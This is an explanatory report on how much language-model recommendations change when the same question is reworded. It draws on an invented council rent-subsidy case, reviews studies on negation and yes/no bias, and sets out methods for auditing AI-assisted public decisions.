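# Paraphrase sensitivity of AI-assisted decisions and what it means for auditability

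## What does it mean for an AI-assisted decision to depend on wording?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, may change their recommendations when the same question is worded differently. Paraphrase sensitivity is how much a model's recommendation changes across rewordings that keep the facts, options and question the same, beyond the variation that identical requests already produce. It matters most for AI-assisted decisions, meaning decisions that a person or body makes after a model has recommended, assessed or summarised something relevant.

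In a hypothetical case, a council helps 600 low-income households with their rent through a scheme that costs £1.8 million a year and ends in March. An officer pastes the briefing paper into the council's chatbot and asks, "Should the council extend the rent subsidy scheme for another year?" The model recommends extending it, on the grounds that evictions would cost the council more. A colleague, unaware of this, pastes in the same paper and asks, "Is it advisable for the council to keep the rent subsidy scheme going for a further twelve months?" The model recommends letting the scheme lapse and spending the money on new homes. Both answers are fluent and give reasons. Either officer could take theirs to the committee, which would have no hint that the other answer exists.

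### From a prompt to a recommendation

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, and the officer types only part of it. In many products it opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the supplier or the employer that set a role, a tone and some limits. Users usually can't see these instructions, so the council's chatbot might have been told to favour prudent budgeting without either officer knowing. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, treats such standing instructions as a layer of policy that teams and contractors often share without formal review. In Mushkani's small pilot, one model judged the same 50 short dilemmas about street space under different instructions. It chose a compromise in 24% of them with a single author's prompt, and in 48% to 52% with prompts from community groups. Those prompts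 stressed different values, so the pilot is evidence about the effect of instructions in general, not the effect of rewording.

The model then builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token and adds it to the text. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, writes the conversion as

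$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{w}\exp(z_w/\tau)}$$

where $z_v$ is the score of token $v$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. Suppose that in the invented case only two continuations are in play, "extend" and "end", and that "extend" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1 the model picks "extend" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 0.2 it is over 99%. Many systems also ignore the least likely tokens altogether. And because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, one unlikely draw early on can carry the whole answer in another direction.

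At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the top-scoring token. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a workbench for comparing model outputs, calls this setting deterministic, but on real servers it is only nearly so. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend slightly on the order of addition, which can vary with server load. These tiny differences can change which token scores highest when the top scores are close. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical prompts at temperature 0 still gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b, both small models from 2024. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Two answers can have hardly a sentence in common and still both recommend that the council extend the scheme. The change that matters for a decision is a flip, a move from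 one category of recommendation to another, such as from yes to no or from yes to uncertain.

Lowering the temperature does not remove the effect of wording. If the colleague's phrasing shifts the scores so that "end" leads by a point, a model at temperature 0 will recommend extending the scheme when one officer asks and ending it when the other does, almost every time. Each officer would then have good reason to think the answer is stable.

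### Four sources of change

Rewording is one of four reasons why two answers to what looks like the same question may differ.

| Source of change | What differs between the requests | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run variation | Nothing: same prompt, same system | The officer sends the identical request again after lunch and gets the opposite advice |
| Paraphrase | Only the words | "Extend for another year" becomes "keep going for a further twelve months" |
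| Framing | What the description puts in the foreground | The briefing reports that 480 of the 600 households kept their homes, or that 120 lost them |
| System change | The model, its settings, the system prompt or the software around them | The supplier swaps in a new model over the weekend |

Żatuchin, who studies which brands chatbots recommend, similarly splits the variance in their answers into sampling, phrasing, choice of model, and version and time, plus the interactions between them. This breakdown has no term for framing. Analyses of public decisions need one, because a careful human reader might also respond to a shift of emphasis, and it isn't obvious that a model should ignore it. Testing is needed to determine where paraphrase ends and framing begins.

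Sensitivity to framing or context is easy to mistake for sensitivity to wording. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (2026) describes a test in which AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss campaigning organisation, asked a model to answer two emails about a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One email, from the office of the Social Democrat Saskia Esken, raised concerns about market concentration. The other, from the office of the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, raised concerns about compliance costs. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model found strong regulation better supported when it replied to Esken and caution better supported when it replied to Merz, with medium confidence both times. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes had no such effect in some cases. The reversal is still troubling, because the evidence on regulation doesn't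 depend on who is asking. But the sender and the stated concerns changed together, so the test is evidence about framing and context, and it doesn't show how the model would have responded to a plain rewording.

Chance can also look like an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a single answer per prompt isn't enough to distinguish a difference between prompts from ordinary sampling variation. The invented case has this flaw. If both wordings lead to "extend" 73% of the time, two officers who ask once each will still get opposite recommendations about 39% of the time by chance alone. To test whether the wording matters, an auditor has to run each version many times and compare the disagreement between versions with the disagreement within each.

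*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compared how much scores vary when a request is repeated and when it is paraphrased. It tested models that look at images of a task in progress and score how far the task has got. The average standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.09 across ten repeats of the same request and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. The ratio may not be the same for advice on rent subsidies.

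The four sources also call for different remedies, and different people are responsible for them. The council can check for repeat-run variation by asking the same question several times and looking at the spread. This doesn't help with paraphrase sensitivity, because repetition would only confirm each officer's own answer, so someone has to vary the wording. If a flip comes from framing, the auditor needs to question whoever wrote the briefing. If it comes from a system change, the auditor needs to question the supplier. The supplier's version number may not show whether the system changed because, as Żatuchin notes, providers can alter routing, safety filters and other components without changing it.

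*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) offers some evidence that it matters how a model's answer is checked. The study used 6,000 questions to compare ways of deciding when an answer is safe to act on. Asking the same model again at a different temperature was the weakest check, and using a different prompt or a model from another family worked better.

### Chatbots in government offices

Many real officials are in a similar position to the invented officers. AlgorithmWatch looked at what the German, Swiss and British governments disclose about chatbots that do research, write summaries and suggest ideas for officials. Baden-Württemberg has F13, Hamburg has LLMoin, and the Swiss federal administration has GovGPT, which runs on Meta's LLaMA model. Britain had Redbox, a secure front end to commercial models. The transparency record from DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, describes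 Redbox's search function as an aid to decision-making and policy development.

Redbox had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down. *Building better government*, a web page from the team behind Redbox, reports a total of 150,000 chats and 1.3 million messages and attributes the closure to the spread of Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini through departments. The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version, which had by then changed so much from the original that the department renamed it DBT Assist (Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to Assist*). This is the most extreme form of system change for an auditor, because no one can rerun a question from that summer on Redbox.

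Newer figures on use by officials vary widely, largely because the surveys ask different things:

- In the British civil service's own survey of autumn 2025, which drew 343,961 responses, 27% said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*.
- Almost half of the senior Irish civil servants who answered a union survey use AI at least weekly, and just over a quarter daily, as The Irish Times' *Use of artificial intelligence among senior civil servants ‘increasingly common’* (2026) reports.
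- Castro (2026), in *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, takes the figure in the title from a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, which Google sponsored.

These numbers count both officials who tidy up an email and officials who ask whether a scheme should continue, so at best they give an upper bound on how many decisions a model's advice influences. Government use is clearly growing. Austria began rolling out its own GovGPT, unrelated to the Swiss one, in July 2026 for drafts, summaries and first analyses. OTS's *Pröll* (2026), a government press release, states the aim of equipping more than 180,000 federal employees with AI tools.

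It is much harder to find out what officials type. Berlin's BärGPT has a free-form chat function in which staff write their own prompts, according to its developer, CityLAB Berlin. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), which draws on 31 interviews in eight administrations, found that civil servants often use commercial tools outside official channels, where their employer may hold no record. Freedom of information requests have revealed little. A request by New Scientist produced seven prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used any in his capacity as minister.

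In all these uses the model advises and an official decides. In a fully automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone deciding. Full automation may become more common, since Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026) reports that the Swiss government wants to automate more of its consultations between offices and its examination of cases. Some tools aren't suited to it, however. British evaluators of Extract, which turns planning documents into digital records, concluded that it could not run as an automated solution and that users had to review and correct its output, according to the team's *Insights* page.

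An automated process usually uses the same prompt template for every case, so a different template might have shifted outcomes across all of them. When a model advises officials instead, each official words the question afresh, and two similar cases can end differently because the officials phrased them differently. An official can also reject the advice, so a different recommendation does not always change the decision. This protection is weaker when the official has seen only one of the answers the model would have given to different wordings.

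### What auditability requires

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check how a decision came about and whether it would have survived irrelevant changes. Technical work often concentrates on how the decision came about. Mushkani would measure auditability by whether a reviewer can trace an output to a particular version of a prompt, and whether the logged configuration reproduces the output. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which describes a hazard-analysis tool, requires only a trail of digital fingerprints that proves what text went to the model and what came back, because suppliers don't guarantee identical output. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) define an audit trail more broadly, as a chronological, tamper-evident record that ties technical events to the people who approved them. All three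 proposals would help an auditor find out what happened.

Suppose the council in the invented case has kept a complete and accurate record: the officer's question, the briefing paper, the system prompt, the model version, the temperature, the answer and the committee's approval. An auditor replays the exchange by running the recorded prompt again on the recorded system, and the model again recommends extending the scheme. The auditor still cannot learn from the record that a colleague's equally reasonable wording produced the opposite recommendation. The only way to find out whether a recommendation depends on wording is to give the model other, equally reasonable wordings of the question.

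## When do two wordings ask the same question?

An auditor who rewords an officer's question needs to know that the new version means the same thing. If it doesn't, a different recommendation may be correct. But an auditor who allows only trivial rewordings will miss most of the ways real officers differ in phrasing their questions.

### From formatting to added context

Rewordings differ in how much information they carry about the decision, from none to a good deal. In the invented case, the original question is "Should the council extend the rent subsidy scheme for another year?"

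| Change | Example | Should the recommendation stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | The options appear as "(A) extend, (B) end" instead of "1. extend, 2. end" | Yes |
| Synonyms | "Should the council prolong the rent subsidy scheme for another year?" | Yes |
| Sentence structure | "Should the rent subsidy scheme be extended by the council for another year?" | Yes |
| Register or dialect | "D'you reckon the council ought to keep the rent scheme going another year?" | Yes |
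| Negation | "The council should not extend the scheme. Do you agree?" | Yes, but the answer word has to change |
| Gain or loss framing | The briefing reports that 120 of the 600 households lost their homes, not that 480 kept them | Arguable |
| Added context | "I'm the cabinet member for finance. Should the council extend the scheme?" | Not necessarily |

Even formatting changes that look trivial are worth testing. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

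Even a near-synonym can change a question. "Prolong" is a fair substitute for "extend", but replacing "subsidy" with "handout" adds a judgement. The invented officers' two questions also differ slightly, since "should" can refer to the council's duty to the households, while "is it advisable" is mainly about prudence. Most readers would still expect the same recommendation for both. A model may infer something about the person asking from their dialect, and that might reasonably affect how it explains its answer, but dialect has no bearing on whether the scheme is worth £1.8 million.

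When one wording reports gains and the other reports losses, a changed answer is no longer clearly an error. A reader who knows there were 600 households can work out either number from the other, so the facts are the same. But the writer chose which number to report, and a careful reader may take that choice as a hint about what the writer thinks is unusual. If the briefing leaves out the total, the two versions don't contain the same facts.

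When one wording adds context, a different answer is not in itself an error. The cabinet member for finance may need budget advice that a housing officer doesn't. An auditor can still object if the answers also differ on what the evidence shows, as they did in AlgorithmWatch's test with the two emails, but must then argue that the added context was irrelevant to that question.

### Checking that a rewrite keeps the meaning

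*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AUGMENT, a framework that rewords sentences by making one kind of change at a time. It can change prepositions, substitute synonyms, switch between active and passive voice, or rewrite a sentence in a formal style or in African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 get explicit rules for each kind of change, such as replacing only the prepositions, and write up to five candidates per sentence.

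A candidate then has to pass three filters:

- Instruction adherence means that the rewrite makes the requested change and no other. Software checks this by tagging parts of speech or by classifying formality and dialect.
- Semantic similarity means closeness in meaning to the original. A model that compares sentences has to give the pair a score of at least 0.75.
- Realism means that a real user might have written the sentence. The filter uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, and rejects a rewrite whose perplexity is more than 2.5 times the original's.

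Chataigner and colleagues tested the filters by having people judge 4,452 paraphrases. Two annotators judged independently and a third broke ties. The F1 score in the table combines the share of paraphrases accepted by the filters that the annotators also accepted with the share of good paraphrases that the filters accepted. A perfect score is 100. Kappa measures how far the two annotators agreed beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for full agreement. The ranges cover the two models that wrote the paraphrases.

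| Kind of rewording | Filters against annotators (F1) | Annotator against annotator (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 91.2 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Prepositions | 89.7 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| African American English | 79.5 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| Synonyms | 76.8 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| Active or passive voice | 53.6 | 0.33 to 0.51 |

The annotators rejected more than half of the voice changes that the filters had accepted. On synonyms, the two annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance, and most disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural. None of the annotators had formal expertise in African American English. The F1 scores may also overstate how well the filters work, because the team chose the thresholds that best matched the annotators' labels and then scored the filters on the same labels.

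Chataigner and colleagues then tested nine open models on questions about social stereotypes and general knowledge. The averages hid differences between types of rewording. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 0.12% on average across all the controlled rewordings, but it rose by 1.9% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% with voice changes. The filters are weakest for voice changes, so some of that fall may come from rewrites that damaged the question. The team also kept the original sentence when no candidate passed, which pulls the measured effect towards zero.

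Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, used a simpler procedure that a council's auditor could copy. Their benchmark has 285 short scenes in which a model has to choose whether to deal first with a person or animal at little risk or an object about to be damaged. One model rewrote every scene. It had to keep the numbers, the physical facts and both options in their original order, and it couldn't add hazards, moral rules or a third option. In one scene, a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are out in the rain. The rewrite opens with the rain instead of the dog and keeps everything else.

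Two other models then independently judged whether each rewrite had the same meaning, kept the constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording. Li and colleagues dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any count, which left 262. They found no change of meaning in the 50 they read themselves, a check that matters because AI judges may share blind spots with an AI rewriter. Rewording changed the share of responses that put the person or animal first by about three percentage points or less for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, and the uncertainty ranges included zero. Even with similar totals, the answer could have changed in individual scenes.

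The team never used the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep, because doing so could have unintentionally biased the result. A researcher who sees a model's answer change may look harder for a difference in meaning and discard the pair, which makes the model look more consistent than it is, while one who wants a striking result may keep doubtful pairs. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that uses human annotators. Three annotators judged 328 pairs, covering 29 types of paraphrase, before anyone had run a model on them. However, the researchers kept the pairs that annotators flagged, treating them as rare but valid synonyms, and a model's failure on one of those pairs is harder to interpret.

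A model that always recommends "extend" would pass any paraphrase test, so checking for equivalence isn't enough. Li and colleagues therefore also wrote scenes in which the facts change and the answer should too. In one original scene, a cat jumps from a table onto thick carpet as a porcelain cup falls towards tiles. In the altered version, the cat falls from a high balcony towards stone and the cup falls towards a padded box. Each of the nine models chose the side facing the greater damage in at least 85% of its responses to the altered scenes. The council's auditor could similarly raise the scheme's cost in the question from £1.8 million to £18 million.

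### The Syntactic Framing Fragility audit

Negation needs a further check, because the auditor has to convert the answer as well as the question. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested whether 23 models take the same side in an ethical dilemma when the proposal is worded with and without a negation. The models, most of them current around the end of 2025, were eight American commercial models, seven Chinese commercial ones and eight small open ones from American developers. Elkins and Chun chose 14 dilemmas with no obvious right answer, from seven fields including medicine, finance, business and war.

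In one scenario, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has a chance to rob a store. The model reads the scenario and a proposal, then answers "agree" or "disagree". Each proposal comes in four forms, called frames, and each model answered each frame 30 times. The paper reports 39,975 valid decisions, but 23 models could have produced at most 38,640. The larger number includes three models that the authors dropped because too many of their answers were unusable.

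Agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" look like the same opinion, so Elkins and Chun convert every answer into a vote for or against the action. They call this logical polarity normalization. The table shows the conversion for the robbery scenario and the share of votes for the action, averaged over all 14 scenarios.

| Proposal | Counts as a vote for the action | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
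|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" | Agree | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery" | Disagree | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" | Agree | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" | Disagree | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

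For each model and scenario, the index is the highest share in any frame minus the lowest. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a model that takes the same side in every frame scores 0. The mean was 0.52, and 45% of model-scenario pairs scored 0.5 or more. The small open models averaged 0.81, and both commercial groups averaged 0.36. Individual models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B, with GPT-5.1 at 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71. Answers varied most in scenarios about theft, a tax protest, civilian deaths in war and giving up income for one's values, and hardly at all in a scenario about patient confidentiality.

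Random sampling doesn't explain the gaps. In a separate check, the mean index was 0.67 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.80 at a temperature of 0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Elkins and Chun also compared two pairs of related models, each with one version that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The figure was 0.48 without reasoning and 0.23 with it for Grok 4.1, and 0.39 and 0.32 for Kimi K2. They warn that the paired models may differ in other ways, and that the reasoning version did worse in some scenarios. The answer form may also have contributed to the difference. It puts the decision before the reasons, so a model with no separate reasoning stage gives its decision before it has written any reasons.

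### What does "disagree" mean?

The authors' conclusion is that negation is the main point of failure, and that models respond to "rob the store" while ignoring the "not". This depends on treating disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Write $O(A)$ for "someone ought to do $A$". Disagreeing with "they should not do $A$" then says only that $A$ is permissible, and

$$\neg O(\neg A) \;\not\Rightarrow\; O(A).$$

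Suppose a councillor thinks the case for the rent scheme is evenly balanced, so that the council could reasonably extend it or let it lapse. She disagrees with both "The council should extend the scheme" and "The council should not extend the scheme". Her view is coherent, but the conversion records a vote against extension and then a vote for it, which gives her the maximum index of 1. This is likely to matter in the audit, because it used dilemmas with no obvious answer and gave the models no way to say that either course would be acceptable.

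A model that answers "disagree" to everything also scores 1. The small open models' figures of 0.29 and 0.80 mean that they disagreed with 71% of the "should" proposals and 80% of the "should not" proposals. A model that missed the word "not" would disagree equally often with both, but so would a model that processed it correctly and tended to disagree regardless of wording. The first two frames are not enough to distinguish these models.

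Independent studies provide evidence of such habits. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most of the models they tested, unlike people, tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so the phrasing of the question influenced the decision. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* reports that models gave more negative judgements when they had to choose between two answers than when they could use a continuous scale.

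Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. In English, all five gave the negative answer more often when a neutral choice between two options was reworded as a yes/no question. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the results for questions beginning "Do you disagree" don't fit this well. Answering "no" to these questions means accepting the statement, and every model accepted statements less often than in the neutral version. GPT-4o's acceptances fell from 2,129 to 1,476. This looks more like a tendency to reject statements, although the neutral version always listed the accepting option first, which may have inflated the number of acceptances.

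Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, was able to separate these causes with 1.35 million trials on ten newer models. Each model faced the same dilemmas with "approve" and with "oppose", and with "yes" printed before "no" and after it. Let $d$ be how often a model favours a course of action when "yes" is the word that favours it, minus how often it does so when "no" is. A coherent model scores 0. If $d_{\text{yf}}$ is the value with "yes" printed first and $d_{\text{nf}}$ the value with "no" printed first, then

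$$d_{\text{yf}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} - d_{\text{nf}})}_{\text{printed position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} + d_{\text{nf}})}_{\text{answer word}}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, $d_{\text{yf}}$ was −0.91, the sum of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. The model was strongly biased toward "no" and somewhat biased toward whichever option came last. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, with −0.40 for the word and −0.33 for the position. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, neither model showed a clear preference for rejecting the proposal itself.

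Elkins and Chun also audited both models, using an answer form that prints "disagree" last. A tendency to choose the last option would raise the models' scores in that audit even if they handled every "not" correctly. But nobody has shown that the tendency to answer "no" carries over to "disagree", and Sonnet, which had the stronger tendency overall, has the lower index (0.44 against 0.71). The tendency therefore probably explains only part of the scores.

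Models also have trouble with negation itself. The audit's interpretation relies partly on *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), which reports that older models such as GPT-Neo gave similar outputs with and without a negation, and that larger models did worse. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that the models it covers were much less accurate on negated prompts, yet their internal scores moved consistently in response to the negation, often without changing the final answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed dramatically between a negative prefix and the word "not", even though the meaning was the same.

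### Are the conditional frames equivalent?

The "even if" and "not ... if" frames are harder to defend as paraphrases. "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" supposes that robbery is the only way. Someone could agree with that sentence and still reject "They should rob the store" because a charity might pay for the surgery.

The "not ... if" frame can also misclassify people's views, which is easier to see in the rent case. There, the statement would read, "The council should not keep the 600 households in their homes if it means extending the scheme." An officer who wants to let the scheme lapse and build new homes might well disagree, because the sentence seems to say that the council should leave people homeless. The conversion would then count that officer as supporting extension.

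It is also unclear what the "not" applies to. The sentence could mean that the council has a duty to stop keeping people housed, or only that it has no duty to house them at that price. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) requires that a negated sentence make clear what the negation covers and that it negate the whole original statement, not just part of it. The "not ... if" frame would probably fail both requirements.

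The results for this frame also count against the idea that models ignore the "not". Without that word, the sentence about the daughter is close to the "even if" version, so models that ignored it should disagree with both versions at similar rates. The small open models disagreed with the "even if" version 54% of the time and the "not ... if" version 97% of the time. The most likely explanation is that they interpreted the "not ... if" version as a proposal to abandon a child.

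If we compare only the frames where "agree" counts as a vote for the action, most of the effect of a habit of disagreeing disappears. The average share rose between "should" and "even if" by 17 percentage points for the small open models, 9 for the American commercial models and 4 for the Chinese ones. These are averages over scenarios, in which larger changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so they aren't directly comparable with the index of 0.52. Still, they suggest that much of the index comes from how models handle "disagree", so it is a poor guide to what happens when an officer swaps "extend" for "keep going".

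Elkins and Chun acknowledge part of this, writing that their frames keep the logical content but may differ pragmatically, in what a listener takes the speaker to imply. "Should not" suggests somebody was considering the action, which may prompt a different line of reasoning. They also say they have not identified a causal mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that models ignore the "not".

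The inconsistency would matter to an official whatever its cause. If a model rejects both "The council should extend the scheme" and "The council should not extend the scheme", what the committee hears depends on which sentence the officer chose. But the remedy depends on the cause. An auditor can look for the cause, for example by adding plain facts from the briefing, such as "The scheme costs £1.8 million a year", and checking whether the model disagrees with those too.

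The auditor can also ask the model what the council should do, rather than asking it to agree or disagree, and have someone else sort its free-text answers into "extend", "end" and "uncertain". Huang tried this with moral dilemmas, using two models from different families to sort the answers. Their labels matched on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored.

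## How is sensitivity to wording measured?

Measuring paraphrase sensitivity means comparing how often answers differ between wordings with how often they differ between repeat runs of the same wording. The calculation is simple, but the same answers can produce very different figures depending on the measure, and careless scoring can count flips where the advice didn't change.

### The procedure

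In the invented rent case, the auditor would take six steps:

1. Fix the decision and the answer categories, such as "extend", "end" and "uncertain", and write down where awkward answers belong, for example "extend for six months".
2. Write the paraphrases and check their meaning before seeing any answers.
3. Run each wording several times, every time in a fresh session, and mix the wordings up so that a slow hour at the supplier doesn't affect only one of them.
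4. Sort the answers into the categories without knowing which wording produced them.
5. Subtract the disagreement between repeat runs of the same wording.
6. Report the result with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

Measured sensitivity to wording depends on the number of categories. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 AI judges, which are models used to grade or label text. It ran each judge on 880 items under two instructions that differed only in wording. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points beyond repeat-run variation. Merging the same ratings into "high" and "low" reduced that drop to 7.4 points. An auditor who sorts advice into five degrees of "extend" will therefore find more flips than one who uses two categories.

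Unclear categories can also look like sensitivity to wording. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (*What Did I Do Wrong?*, 2024) had Llama 3 sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, using 30 wordings of the instruction. The ten questions with the most variable labels were all about dates, and the category names didn't make clear that a date counts as a number. After the team added a sentence saying so, the model labelled a question about the Hindenburg crash correctly under 29 of the 30 wordings, up from 17.

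Fresh sessions matter because an earlier answer in the same conversation becomes part of the next prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both through a direct connection and through an agent tool that passed it items in batches of fifty and didn't expose the temperature setting. On coherence, the model's repeated answers matched 99.8% of the time through the direct connection and 68.4% through the tool. The measured drop from rewording was 20.6 points through the direct connection and 12.4 through the tool. The council's auditor should therefore test the chatbot that officers actually use, with its system prompt in place.

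The number of runs an auditor needs depends on what they want to know. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and the least stable questions needed 15 runs. Estimating how often a wording produces a given answer takes far more runs. If a wording yields "extend" 70% of the time, 11 runs estimate that figure only to within about 27 percentage points either way.

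### Disagreement within and between wordings

Suppose the auditor uses two categories and has run five wordings so often that chance no longer matters.

| Wording (invented case) | Rate of "extend" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "Should the council extend the rent subsidy scheme for another year?" | 0.9 | 18% |
| "Should the council prolong the rent subsidy scheme for another year?" | 0.8 | 32% |
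| "Should the rent subsidy scheme be extended by the council for another year?" | 0.9 | 18% |
| "Is it advisable for the council to keep the rent subsidy scheme going for a further twelve months?" | 0.4 | 48% |
| "D'you reckon the council ought to keep the rent scheme going another year?" | 0.7 | 42% |

If a wording yields "extend" at rate $p$, two runs of it disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The average over the five wordings is 31.6%. If another wording has rate $q$, one run of each wording disagrees with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$, and the average over the ten possible pairs is 40.2%. Excess disagreement is the difference, 8.6 percentage points. So almost four fifths of the disagreement between two officers who use different wordings would occur even if they used the same one.

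The excess has a simple interpretation. For any two wordings,

$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{different wordings}}-\underbrace{\tfrac12\left[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{same wording}}=(p-q)^2.$$

Every wording belongs to four of the ten pairs, so averaging over the pairs gives the excess for the whole set. This average is the mean squared difference between the rates. In the rent case, the ten squared differences add up to 0.86, so the excess is 0.086.

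Squaring the differences makes the effect look smaller than it is. The square root of 0.086 is 0.29, so the rates typically differ by about 29 points. Most of the average also comes from one wording. Pairs that include "Is it advisable" contribute 0.75 of the 0.86 total, and without that wording the excess would be only 1.8 points. An auditor who reports 8.6 points should therefore attach the table of rates, so the committee can see that this wording usually produces the opposite advice.

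With more than two categories, the excess for a pair of wordings is

$$\tfrac12\sum_c (p_c-q_c)^2,$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the rates at which the two wordings yield category $c$. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the same expression with the opposite sign, because they subtract repeat agreement from agreement across wordings. They point out that it is zero only if two wordings produce exactly the same rates, which hardly ever happens. Proving that the excess is above zero therefore says little, and its size is what counts. They treat anything under 2 points as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. With two categories, 2 points corresponds to rates about 14 points apart.

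Published figures may use a slightly different definition. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also splits total disagreement into a part within wordings and a part between them, but its pairs can contain the same wording twice. By that definition, total disagreement in the rent case is 38.5%, with 31.6 percentage points within wordings and 6.9 between them.

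### What too few runs and low temperatures do

An auditor sees only the shares observed in a limited number of runs, not the true rates. Chance makes those shares differ even when the wording has no effect. With $R$ runs per wording, the mean squared difference overstates the effect of wording by the same-wording disagreement divided by $R$. In the rent case, that adds about 3 points with ten runs and 16 points with two, which is almost twice the real effect.

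The remedy is to estimate same-wording disagreement from pairs of distinct runs. If $n$ of $R$ runs yield "extend", the estimate is

$$\frac{2n(R-n)}{R(R-1)}.$$

If the rates in the table came from only ten runs each, the corrected estimate of same-wording disagreement would be 35.1%, and the excess would be 5.1 points instead of 8.6.

Feng and colleagues checked this correction by giving a model identical prompts under different labels, so that the true effect of wording was zero. With two runs per prompt and candidate order, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one −0.005. Slightly negative estimates like this are normal, and an auditor who rounds them up to zero will overstate the average. In another test, the correction lowered the estimate for Qwen3.6 from 0.025 to 0.005 and the estimate for Gemma 3 from 0.019 to 0.018, which reversed which model seemed more sensitive.

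Lowering the temperature can raise excess disagreement while making the model look steadier. If each wording in the rent case always yielded its more common answer at temperature 0, four wordings would always lead to "extend" and one to "end". Four of the ten pairs would disagree, so disagreement between wordings would be 40%, almost the same as before. But repeat runs would never disagree, so the excess would rise from 8.6 points to 40.

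In Feng and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced disagreement within prompts from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised the part due to wording from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected score for wording stayed at 0.055, so it would not have shown the change. The changes went in the same direction in Gemma 4 31B and on new questions and prompts. An auditor should test at the temperature the council uses and report that temperature with the result.

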